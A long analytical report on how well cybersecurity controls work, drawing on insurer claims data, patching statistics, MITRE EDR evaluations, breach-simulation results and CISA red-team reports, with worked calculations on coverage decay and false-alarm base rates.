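The newer study is better in one respect, because its analysts looked at how much of a control each firm has and not only whether the firm has it. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with EDR went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach, which compounds to about 34% over four steps. MFA that resists phishing went with a 9% lower likelihood than MFA that doesn't. A steady improvement with coverage is more convincing than a yes-or-no difference, because we would expect it if the control works. But well-run firms probably also have higher coverage, so this pattern doesn't rule out confounding.

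### Security products that go with more claims

Some security products are associated with higher risk. A VPN is supposed to keep outsiders off the internal network, but a VPN device that a firm runs itself is reachable from the internet, so a flaw in it can let an attacker directly into that network.

In At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, firms using Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with no detectable VPN, and firms using other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely. Firm size could explain part of this, because At-Bay's largest customers made ransomware claims about 4.5 times as often as its smallest in 2025, and large firms may be more likely to run on-premises VPNs. At-Bay's summary doesn't mention adjusting for size.

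However, At-Bay also has more direct evidence against these devices, because it records how attackers got in. VPNs were the entry point in 73% of the ransomware claims from 2025 with a known route, up from 38% in 2023. Customer size can't explain why attackers came in through the VPN. In the second half of 2025, the criminal group Akira attacked customers with SonicWall devices, often locking their data within hours or minutes of getting in. At-Bay concluded that the group chose its victims by the device they used.

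Getting rid of its VPN wouldn't necessarily spare a firm 73% of ransomware attacks, because some attackers would find another way in. Staff would also still need remote access. At-Bay recommends replacing VPN devices with cloud services. Its *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) reports that firms with their own VPN devices were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with a cloud VPN or none.

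The finding about the type of device has lasted, but advice about particular brands goes out of date quickly. The studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed singled out Fortinet and Pulse Secure. At-Bay's 2024 data pointed to Cisco and Citrix, and in 2025 SonicWall devices were involved in 55% of its ransomware cases that began with remote access. A firm that had switched to SonicWall because of the earlier results would have been worse off, although Woods and Seymour concluded in effect that firms should choose the right provider.

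Email shows a similar pattern. At-Bay and Coalition both found fewer claims among firms using cloud email than among firms running Microsoft Exchange on their own servers. Google's email customers had the lowest claim rate of any major provider's in 2024, 29% below average, even though their rate had more than tripled in a year. They may be smaller or simpler firms, so Google's service may account for only part of their lower rate.

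Past claims will probably be an even poorer guide to AI systems. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, and they expect models based on past losses to lag behind. They recommend that insurers also use performance tests to set prices.

### What scans miss and what insurers want

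Woods and Seymour warn of a searchlight effect in their ranking, because researchers study what they can measure. Many studies cover open ports and unpatched servers, which are visible from outside an organisation, but only a few cover monitoring and administrator rights, which have to be studied through questionnaires. A control may therefore rank near the bottom, or be missing from the ranking, because few studies have examined it.

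They reply that attackers also see a firm from outside. This is a good argument when an attack begins with a scan for vulnerable devices. It is less relevant to payment fraud, which was At-Bay's most common type of claim in 2025 and usually began with an email. It also doesn't apply to controls that limit damage once an attacker is inside.

The big rating companies keep their scoring methods secret and use no data from inside the firms they rate (Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, 2025). Scores that combine many indicators predict incidents better than single indicators do, but a firm with a bad score can't tell from it which repair would prevent an incident.

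Insurers have better incentives than most vendors. Pain and Romanosky argue that a vendor's warranty covers only the failure of its own product, whereas an insurer benefits from reducing all the losses it covers. But some insurers are also vendors. At-Bay sells managed detection and response, in which analysts watch a customer's computers around the clock, and says this is the most effective control against ransomware.

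At-Bay's evidence for professionally managed EDR is weaker than it sounds. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the Akira cases involving SonicWall devices ended in full encryption, and every firm that avoided it had managed EDR. At-Bay doesn't say how many of the encrypted firms also had it. In 100 such cases, nine firms would have avoided full encryption. If only those nine had the service, it worked every time. If 50 of the 91 encrypted firms also had it, it worked in 9 of 59 cases, or 15%. Claims data may also understate how well the service works, because an attack that analysts stop immediately may never become a claim.

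At-Bay also reports that 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. As with the compromised accounts that had MFA, this doesn't show whether EDR helped unless we know how many of all customers had such a product. If 60% did, EDR made no visible difference. If 80% did, customers with EDR were more than 60% less likely to become victims than those without it.

Rating companies have an interest in showing that their scores predict claims. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* presents Marsh McLennan's finding that Bitsight's measures correlate with incidents, and Bitsight would have had little reason to publish the opposite result. Woods and Seymour acknowledge that none of the industry studies went through academic peer review and that many leave out details of their methods.

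They reply that companies trying to promote their products would be unlikely to invent this ranking, because the measures at the top are hard to sell. A firm's own IT staff can harden systems and install patches by following free public advice. This argument is persuasive for the insurers, which had little to gain from recommending patches, but less so for the rating companies, which sell measurements of how exposed and how well patched a firm is.

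Insurers lose money when they misjudge a customer's risk, so they have a strong incentive to learn from these data. Yet Pain and Romanosky report that insurers still struggle to measure differences in cyber risk between firms precisely. As a result, the terms insurers offer don't always give firms with weak security much reason to improve it.

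## Field measurements of patching and coverage

Insurers' data show which firms make claims, but not how completely those firms had installed the controls they reported. Companies that scan networks from the inside can measure this more directly. Their figures help estimate two terms in the formula R = c × w × e, namely c, the share of systems that have a control, and w, the share of those in which it works. The best data are on patching, because a scanner can detect whether a computer is still running the vulnerable version of a program.

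### From disclosure to installation

A vulnerability normally becomes public with a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Before a patch exists, someone has to find and report the flaw, and the software's maker has to confirm it and write the fix. Delays can start at this stage. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs of reports so large that some programmes for receiving them have shut, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

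An organisation then has to find the machines that need the patch, which is hard when the flawed software is built into other products. Oracle patched a serious flaw in the Java programming platform on 17 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, CISA told companies to check every copy of Java, including those inside other vendors' applications, and Cisco confirmed that some of its products were vulnerable. A company that updated only the Java it had installed itself could have remained exposed.

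Next, someone has to decide how urgent the patch is, test it, get approval and wait for a period when the system can go offline. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes most of the delay to these human steps. The last step is to install the patch and confirm that it has taken effect.

Some of this time is useful, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, US air traffic and other services. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) thought rushed patches were probably a major factor. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some patches for flaws found by AI caused system failures.

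The companies' explanations were more varied. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that Microsoft blamed a network change that exposed a defect in an earlier fix, while JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The US director of national intelligence saw no sign that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Rushed patching plausibly caused some of the outages, but nobody has shown that it caused them all. Even so, the risk is growing. Citigroup's chief executive said the bank was making five to ten times as many software changes as usual.

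### How fast organisations patch

The most useful figures concern flaws that attackers are already using, which CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

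Those figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The median organisation had about 50% more KEV flaws to patch in 2025 than in the earlier year, when it had 11. The 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If they fully fixed just 26%, most KEV flaws were still present on at least some of their systems when the count ended.

Qualys, a vendor of software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records covering four years. The records count each copy of a flaw separately, so one flaw on 500 laptops counts as 500. The table combines Abbasi's figures for the last two years.

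| Copies of KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Patched before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Patched within four weeks of the listing | 73% | 65% |
| Still open after four weeks | About 80 million | 184 million |

The second percentage includes the first. A patch stops nearly every attack that depends on the flaw, so e is close to 1 and each percentage is roughly c × w at that date. If every copy was equally exposed, patching had therefore cut the risk from the average KEV flaw by only about 12% on the day it was listed in 2025, and by 65% four weeks later. CISA lists a flaw only once attackers are using it, so attacks had already begun by the first date.

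How long organisations take to fix half of their known vulnerabilities depends on how fixes are counted. They fix half of all copies of KEV flaws less than four weeks after the flaws are listed. Abbasi gives a median of nine days from detection to repair. When a flaw counts as fixed only once an organisation has removed it from every machine, organisations never reach half.

These answers are compatible because an organisation can patch nine in ten copies of its flaws and still fully patch only about a quarter of the flaws. About 9% of copies in the Qualys data stayed open long term. If a flaw is on 14 machines and each has an independent 91% chance of getting the patch, the chance that all 14 get it is 0.91¹⁴, or about 27%. This is only an illustration, since real gaps cluster on neglected machines.

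Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that needs human approval can go. Abbasi argues that more spending on staff, tools or process cannot close the gap, and that companies need automated patching, which Qualys sells.

The data don't support a fixed limit on patching. Abbasi's totals imply that 45% of copies were still open after four weeks in the first of the four years. The share fell to 27% by 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025. The number of copies that organisations patched within four weeks of a listing rose 59%, from about 216 million in 2024 to about 343 million in 2025, while the total number of copies rose 78%. Some of both increases may reflect more machines in the Qualys data. Abbasi also notes that a minority of organisations consistently patch faster than the rest, which would be odd if everyone were close to a limit.

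Automation could still be the best remedy. It would remove the waiting, but also some of the testing meant to prevent such outages.

### Choosing which flaws to fix

Firms that patch quickly make fewer insurance claims, but attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. They ever exploit only about 5%, according to an estimate that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* takes from Jacobs and colleagues (2021). By November 2026, 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed that year, and the security company VulnCheck knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. That share will rise as attackers exploit more of them and investigators discover attacks they had missed.

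If an organisation can fix only a tenth of its flaws in a month and picks them at random, it will fix about a tenth of the dangerous ones. It would do much better if it knew which flaws attackers were going to use. The KEV catalogue helps with this, but it lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to give earlier warning. It uses data to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days, according to Corona-Fraga and colleagues. An organisation can then address the vulnerabilities with the highest scores first.

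The natural way to test such a system is to record its scores on one day and see which flaws attackers exploit over the next 30 days. The two results that matter are the share of exploited flaws that had high scores and the share of high-scoring flaws that were exploited. In an invented example, attackers exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws, and 350 of those 500 are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. An organisation that fixed those 1,000 would remove 70% of the exploited flaws with 10% of the work of fixing everything, while fixing 1,000 at random would remove about 10%. About two thirds of its effort would still go to flaws that nobody exploited, which is reasonable given how many more of the exploited flaws it would fix.

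A test like this can count a flaw as exploited only if someone noticed the attack. If spies exploit a flaw without being detected, the test counts a low score for that flaw as correct. A system trained on the same kind of records would learn to give such flaws low scores. The test is therefore more convincing evidence about mass attacks than about targeted ones.

Even accurate EPSS scores don't settle what a particular organisation should do. Corona-Fraga and colleagues point out that EPSS scores a flaw, not the organisation that has it. A flaw with a 2% score on the server that holds every customer's records may matter far more than one with a 90% score on a test machine with no network connection. Organisations also need a list of what each machine does and who can reach it, and the ones that struggle to patch often don't have one.

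There are also two reasons not to rely too heavily on prediction. First, some patches take almost no effort. Nobody needs to rank the flaws in a browser that updates itself, and one Windows update can fix many flaws at once, so the effort doesn't grow in proportion to the number of CVEs. Second, past rates of exploitation reflect how hard it used to be to write an exploit, the code that makes use of a flaw. If AI makes exploits much easier to write, attackers may start using flaws they would once have ignored, and scores based on their past behaviour would be too low.

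### How fast attackers now move

*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of its 2026 report, states that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches. This made it the most common way in for the first time, while the misuse of stolen logins fell to 13%. The announcement also says that AI was speeding up attacks "from months to hours". That claim is less solid than the breach figures, which don't by themselves show that AI caused the change.

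The dates make that unlikely. The breaches in Verizon's data run from October 2024 to November 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that this was before attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities increased sharply. Slow patching is a more likely explanation, since it got worse over roughly the same period. The key findings in Verizon's executive summary don't include the time from disclosure to exploitation. They do cover how attackers used AI, which was mostly for familiar methods. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon observed used techniques with one or no known earlier examples.

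The evidence that exploits can be developed within hours comes from individual cases in 2026. Two researchers at the security company Calif used AI to find the Java flaw that Oracle patched in November. Calif says finding it took one hour, writing a working exploit took two more, and the AI cost less than $200. The two were researchers, not criminals, and Inc. Russia reported no public evidence of mass attacks using the flaw.

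Criminals have also moved quickly. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's systems.

Neither case gives a typical time, and people remember the fastest examples, but they show how fast attackers can be. Qualys's nine-day median for patching, the figure most favourable to defenders, is 72 times as long as the three hours in the Java case. Organisations could halve their patching time and still patch too late to stop an attacker who started on the day of disclosure.

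Patching speed makes no difference when a software maker doesn't know about a flaw, because no patch exists. According to IBTimes UK, Google disrupted a planned mass attack by criminals who had used AI to help find a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to have monitoring and a response plan ready. Organisations can also take a system offline until a fix is in place, as CISA urged in October 2026 for websites with serious flaws in the programming language PHP if their owners could not install the fixes.

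### Whether good practice would have stopped the AI-assisted attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more optimistic about ordinary controls. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) discusses attackers who use AI agents to search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, and quotes its conclusion that cybersecurity best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen.

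Journalists disagreed about which practice was missing. Johnson's article describes the weaknesses as ones that organisations should have patched sooner. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers used default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weakly protected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), rather than known vulnerabilities. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* gives the same account. If this account is right, faster patching would have done little against these attacks, because no software update changes a default password. The victims needed better coverage of controls that they probably already had elsewhere.

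The NCSC's finding is believable because its staff deal with these incidents and the weaknesses are old. It also fits the agency's annual review. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes: a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account or a remote-access service.

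It is still an expert judgement, not a measured rate. The reports don't give the number of attacks or a comparison with organisations that followed the advice. "Best practice" is also so broad that investigators could nearly always find some part of it that a victim had neglected. Herley warned about this kind of claim. The NCSC can also judge only the attacks it has seen. Today's AI attack tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

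"Can prevent" is also a statement about efficacy, and the victims are evidence that the controls were often missing. The reassuring finding and the poor patching figures therefore reflect the same problem, which is that organisations mostly know what to do but haven't done it everywhere.

### Gaps in MFA, EDR and account settings

Verizon also measured how quickly third parties, such as suppliers and service providers, fix missing or badly set up MFA on their cloud accounts. Half of these problems were gone within a month, but only 23% of the third parties fixed all of theirs.

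Weak passwords and excessive permissions lasted much longer, with half still unfixed after almost eight months. One likely reason is that removing a permission may stop someone from doing their job, and nobody can be sure who will be affected until they remove it. Turning on MFA, by contrast, annoys people but rarely breaks anything.

These figures come from outside the firms, which makes them more trustworthy than a questionnaire, although Verizon also sells security services. They measure how quickly firms fix known gaps, not how many accounts have MFA. The 77% of third parties that didn't finish fixing their gaps could include one with a single unprotected account in 10,000 and another with no MFA at all.

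Even so, they suggest that many of the firms that count as having MFA in Marsh McLennan's data have unprotected accounts as well.

EDR coverage is harder to measure. The 91% adoption figure in Marsh McLennan's data is a share of firms, and a firm with EDR on every laptop but none of its servers may well count as having it. Measuring c requires a complete list of the firm's computers to compare with the list of those running EDR. The EDR product produces the second list, but the first is difficult to get. A computer that the IT department has forgotten is missing from both lists, so a dashboard can show 100% coverage while that computer has no protection.

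Accounts can also fall outside a company's security controls, even on computers that those controls cover. Verizon found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. The employer's MFA policy doesn't apply to those accounts, and the employer can't close them when someone leaves. Source code was the most common type of data people sent to outside AI services against their employers' rules.

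According to Verizon's executive summary, 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, whether or not their employer approved it. In its press release, Verizon mixes this up with unapproved use, which it reports as having tripled to 45% of employees.

### How coverage decays

Coverage falls unless someone maintains it. For example, a team sets up a new server in a hurry and leaves the EDR software for later. A manager who has lost a phone gets an exception from MFA, and nobody cancels it. A monitoring tool stops receiving data because its digital certificate, which lets one system verify another, has expired. The engineer who knew about all three takes another job. None of these events sets off an alarm, because a control that has stopped working looks much like one that has had nothing to detect.

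A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each month a share d of the protected accounts lose their protection, and that the organisation finds and repairs a share f of the gaps. Coverage settles where losses equal repairs, so c × d = (1 − c) × f, which gives

c = f ÷ (f + d).

The table uses an invented figure of 2% a month for d. The repair speeds in the first two rows are those Verizon found for MFA and for weak passwords and permissions.

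| Speed of repair | f per month | Coverage in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the gaps closed in one month | 50% | 96% |
| Half of the gaps closed in eight months | 8.3% | 81% |
| No repairs | 0% | Falls towards zero |

Without repairs, coverage at a company that started with 100% would fall to 78% after one year and 48% after three, though the company could still truthfully report that it had rolled out the control to everyone.

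The model overestimates coverage in one way, because Verizon's repair times only apply to gaps that someone had found. People only start repairing a gap once they know about it, so checking more often raises coverage even if repairs take just as long. The NCSC's advice on AI-assisted attacks, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, also starts with finding gaps. It lists rigorous asset management first, with regular reviews and probing of everything that outsiders can reach. Tools that automatically restore secure settings find and repair a gap in one step, which may partly explain why firms with such tools made far fewer claims in Marsh McLennan's 2023 data.

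The time between checks also matters more than it used to. According to the NCSC, a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. A company that checks its systems every few months used to have a fair chance of finding a new gap before an attacker did. If attackers search continuously, most gaps will be open to them from the mistake until the next check.

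## Tests with simulated attacks

A scan or an inventory can show that a control is present, but not whether it would stop an attack. The most direct way to find out is to attack it. Employers test their staff this way with fake phishing messages, and similar tests exist for technical controls. Testers know exactly what they did and when, so they can count the attacks that nobody noticed, which isn't possible in studies of real incidents.

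Tests with simulated attacks have three main designs. In a laboratory, testers compare security products on machines set up for the test. In a live network, software can run large numbers of harmless attacks automatically. In a red-team exercise, people try to break into an organisation with its permission. Laboratory tests mostly measure efficacy (e in the formula R = c × w × e), while tests in live networks also reveal controls that are missing or broken (c and w).

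### Product tests in a laboratory

The best-known public tests of detection products come from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Since 2018 it has tested EDR products by re-enacting the attacks of known criminal and spy groups on its own test machines. Vendors volunteer and pay to take part.

MITRE scores each step of the attack separately. At the lowest level, the product records nothing, and at the next, it records the event but raises no alarm. The product raises an alarm at all of the top three levels, which differ in whether it also identifies the purpose of the action and the technique behind it. In separate protection tests, the product is allowed to block the attack, and MITRE notes where it does.

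MITRE publishes these results with little interpretation, so vendors can supply their own. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022 in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. They give the example of CrowdStrike, which claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Its product raised alarms on 64 (37%) of the 174 substeps that made up those steps, recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, and missed 22.

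The two figures are compatible because a step had almost nine substeps on average. A product that raised alarms on a random 37% of substeps would still raise at least one in about 98% of the steps. CrowdStrike could fairly reply that a security team needs one good alarm early in an attack, and that nine alarms about the same thing would waste its time. But a buyer who read only "100%" would not learn that the product had raised no alarm on most of the substeps.

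The 2022 round included nine protection tests, eight with 22 products and one with 17. The products blocked 152 of 193 attacks, or 79%. The rate ranged from 95% in two of the tests to 53% in the only Linux test, although the attack in that test resembled ones that most products had blocked on Windows.

The lowest rate on Windows was 55%, in a test with only two actions, both of which copied system data much as an administrator might. These actions had been part of a longer attack in the detection tests, so the low rate may partly reflect how MITRE divided up that attack. Shen and colleagues also found that some products could detect a whole chain of suspicious events but still blocked it late or not at all.

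Products seem to be improving. Between the 2020 and 2022 rounds, the average share of visible actions that set off an alarm rose from 70% to 86%. However, MITRE imitated different groups and changed its scoring between rounds, so some of the rise may come from the test. Results for a single technique can also vary widely between rounds. Packing up stolen data was visible to every product in 2020 but to only one of 30 in 2022, because the testers did it differently. A good score against one version of a technique is therefore weak evidence of how a product will do against a later version.

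The most serious omission is false alarms. MITRE did not publish how many each product raised in these four rounds, so a product that treated almost everything as suspicious could have scored very well. The tests also don't measure how well customers set up the products. MITRE marks alarms that appeared only after someone changed the product's settings during the test, and in 2022 only four products could detect techniques closely tied to the local environment without such changes. A customer that never adjusts the settings will get less protection than the scores suggest.

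### Automated attacks in live networks

Companies such as Picus Security sell software that imitates known attack techniques inside a customer's network without doing damage. The software checks whether any control blocked the attack, whether any system logged it, and whether it raised an alert. The vendor pools the results from its customers.

*Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes the newest figures, which come from more than 338 million simulated attacks between January and June 2026. Picus Security reported the 2025 figures in a press release. All of these figures are the vendor's own data.

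| Simulated attacks | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 62% | 69% |
| Logged | 54% | 58% |
| Raised an alert | 14% | 14% |

The 14% alert rate is a share of all the attacks, including those that controls blocked, which may not need an alert. If the three figures cover the same simulations, 31% of attacks got through in 2026, and at most 14% of all attacks both got through and raised an alert. At least 55% of the attacks that got through therefore raised no alert, which is a poor result.

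The overall blocking rate of 69% is also an average over very different attacks. Controls blocked about 90% of attempts to spread to other computers by one conspicuous method, but only about 10% of attempts to look around the network and collect data. Once the simulated attacker had logged in, controls blocked 37% of its actions. If a test library contained only the first two kinds of attack, the same defences would block 69% of them in a 74 to 26 mix, but 50% in an even mix.

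The trend in Picus's results is hard to interpret. The blocking rate fell from 69% in 2024 to 62% in 2025 and then recovered. Defences may have weakened and then improved, but Picus's customers and the attacks it simulates can also change from year to year. SecurityBrief US reports that in the 2026 results, blocking of stealthy techniques fell from 53% to 47% even though the average rose.

Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* put the number of simulations at 160 million for 2025, and it has since more than doubled. The extra simulations add less certainty than they seem to, because repeating an attack in the same network will usually give the same result. It matters more how many organisations take part and how typical they are. Organisations that pay for simulations probably care more about security than most, so the average firm may do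 worse. Picus also has a commercial interest in finding gaps, since it sells the tools for finding them.

### Red-team exercises

Red teams imitate a skilled attacker for weeks or months. The exercises mainly test whether they can reach the organisation's most important systems and whether its defenders notice. Companies can hire commercial red teams but usually keep the reports private. CISA runs exercises for other organisations at public expense and publishes some of the results without naming the organisations.

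In 2022, a CISA team tested a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure (CISA, 2023). CISA described the organisation's security as mature, but the team still gained lasting access and moved between several sites. MFA prompts then kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time to carry out its plan for another.

A large federal agency did much worse in 2023, when CISA tested it without warning the defenders. CISA's team got in through a web server that the agency had left unpatched for three months. CISA promptly reported the flaw to the agency's contacts for the exercise, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. The team gained control of two separate parts of the network and used one to reach another organisation. A bug in the team's software produced 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag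 it as unusual. After five months the security team still did not appear to be investigating, so CISA told it about the exercise.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test at another infrastructure organisation, where the defenders did better. The team sent phishing messages to 13 people, and one of them ran the malicious files, but a control the team had not known about stopped the attack. The team then found a back door, probably left by an earlier security tester. Within about two weeks it controlled the Windows network, and it later reached several sensitive systems, but it never found a route to the industrial equipment.

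Once CISA had reported the back door, the organisation's defenders hunted the red team and eventually reduced its foothold to four computers. The red team and the organisation's contacts for the exercise then decided that the defenders should stop blocking it so that the exercise could continue. The hunt shows that the defenders could pursue an attacker they knew about, but not that they would have found one without being told.

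These reports are most useful for what they show about particular controls. At the federal agency, for example, an identity management system blocked several common ways of misusing stolen logins on the accounts it covered, but the agency had never enrolled some of its most powerful accounts. The team got around the system partly by using unenrolled accounts, two of which had passwords more than eight years old.

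The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), tests military networks on a larger scale. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* lists 45 assessments, carried out during military exercises, that the office funded in the 2021 financial year. A year later, DOT&E concluded that years of such assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. It also reported that staff shortages limited how well its red teams could imitate a hostile state. In the 2023 financial year, it found that even relatively simple attacks using radio signals had disrupted critical missions.

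A red team that is short of staff may be weaker than a real state attacker. If it gets in anyway, the state could probably get in too, but if it fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

These tests don't measure the share of organisations that a skilled attacker could break into. Organisations volunteer for most of CISA's exercises, and CISA decides which reports to publish. The teams also have a deadline and must avoid doing damage, which makes their job harder, but they don't risk prison if caught.

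### A controlled experiment with human attackers

A red-team report can't show how the exercise would have gone with one more control in place. To find out, testers would have to attack the same network with and without the control, using a second team that had learned nothing from the first attempt.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, organisers set up practice machines, hide a piece of text called a flag on each, and invite people to break in and find it. The organisers decide which controls each machine has, and a captured flag proves that the attacker broke in. Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021), at the University of Oxford, used this format for a small experiment in *Control effectiveness: a capture-the-flag study*. They wanted to help organisations and insurers estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place.

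The same group had already asked 30 security practitioners to rate 20 standard controls (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021, *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*). A majority rated every control effective or very effective. When each practitioner picked up to three favourites, no control got more than seven votes. These answers don't help a firm choose between controls, so an experiment was a sensible next step.

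But skilled testers are scarce and expensive, so experiments like this tend to be small. Suppose that four out of five testers capture the flag on an unprotected machine, and two out of another five capture it on a protected one. The success rate is half as high on the protected machine, but a difference at least this large would turn up about half the time even if the control did nothing. Such an experiment is better for learning how testers get around a control than for measuring how much it helps.

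There is also nobody defending a typical practice machine. This matters most for controls that work by warning someone.

### Four steps to detection

Detecting an attack requires a system to record the event, a rule to match it, the match to raise an alert, and a person to act on the alert. CISA's reports on the federal agency and the second infrastructure organisation describe failures at every step.

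Both organisations had gaps in what they recorded. The infrastructure organisation had some old computers without EDR, and the red team stayed on them for months without anyone noticing. The federal agency lacked some logs because of hardware failures and short retention periods. It also did not monitor one kind of internet traffic, because it believed its parent body was doing so.

**Matching.** EDR at the infrastructure organisation recognised only a few of the team's tools. The federal agency's defenders found one tool and wrote a rule to catch it. The rule found several similar files but missed all six of the team's other remote-control systems.

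The infrastructure organisation had an alert for new accounts with the highest level of access, but someone had disabled it, so it didn't go off when the team created such accounts.

The infrastructure organisation's EDR stopped the phishing attack and raised an alert, but nobody read the alert. At the federal agency, system administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security team knowing.

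A sequence like this can fail often even if each step usually works. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the organisation will respond to 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attacks. In Picus's data, the first step, logging the attack, succeeded 58% of the time. If every alert came from a logged attack, only about a quarter of logged attacks raised an alert, so most of the failures after logging happened in the second and third steps. Picus attributes 49% of the problems with detection rules to poor performance and 41% to faults in collecting logs.

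Automated simulations usually stop before the fourth step, so exercises with people are useful. CISA's team ran fake ransomware on the computers of nine employees at the infrastructure organisation. Two reported it, and the defenders then found every affected machine. Five others probably just restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working.

### Why most alarms are false

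An organisation could catch more attacks by raising more alerts, but most of the extra ones would be false. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and ten of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alarms;
- 0.001 × 999,990 = about 1,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 analysts working eight hours a day to get through them.

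This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are very rare among the events, even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more alarms than the attacks do. With b as the share of events that are malicious, d as the share of those that the detector catches, and f as the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

b × d ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f].

Raising d from 99% to 100% would give the company one more true alarm every ten days. Cutting f from 0.1% to 0.001% would reduce false alarms to ten a day, so about half of all alarms would be real. For most buyers, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the last percentage point of detection, but MITRE's results did not include it.

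Accuracy, the usual measure in research on detection algorithms, does not reveal this problem. The detector above classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly. Le argues for other reasons that benchmark accuracy is not a stable estimate of performance in an organisation.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is an interview study of analysts who work through these alarms in security operations centres. The analysts described large numbers of false alarms, but attributed most of them to legitimate behaviour. In these cases the rule works as written, but the cause is harmless, such as an administrator running a scan. More precise matching won't remove these alarms, because an intruder's scan could look the same, so the analyst has to know who normally runs scans and when.

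This makes the 14% alert rate look less bad. Staff do many of the quiet actions that Picus simulates, such as looking through files, all day. If an organisation raised an alert for each of them, its analysts would soon ignore alerts.

One way to reduce false alarms is to combine events. Suppose the company's million events come from 10,000 computers, with 100 events each, and all ten malicious events are on the same computer. If the detector raises an alarm only when it has flagged at least three events on one computer, it will still almost certainly catch the attack, because it will flag nine or ten of the malicious events. If wrong flags are independent, only one or two clean computers a day will reach three flags, compared with 1,000 false alarms when every flag raises an alarm.

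In practice, the gain is smaller because false alarms are not independent, and one administrator's script can trigger several at once. But the calculation supports Shen and colleagues' view that products need to connect the steps of an attack. They found that 25 of the 30 products in the 2022 round recorded enough data to link the steps on each computer they supported, but found no evidence that any product used data from one computer to protect another.

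### From a test score to a real risk

A simulated attack shows whether a control works in a particular network, on the day of the test, against a method the testers know. It doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed, because that depends on how many try, which methods they choose and how long they persist.

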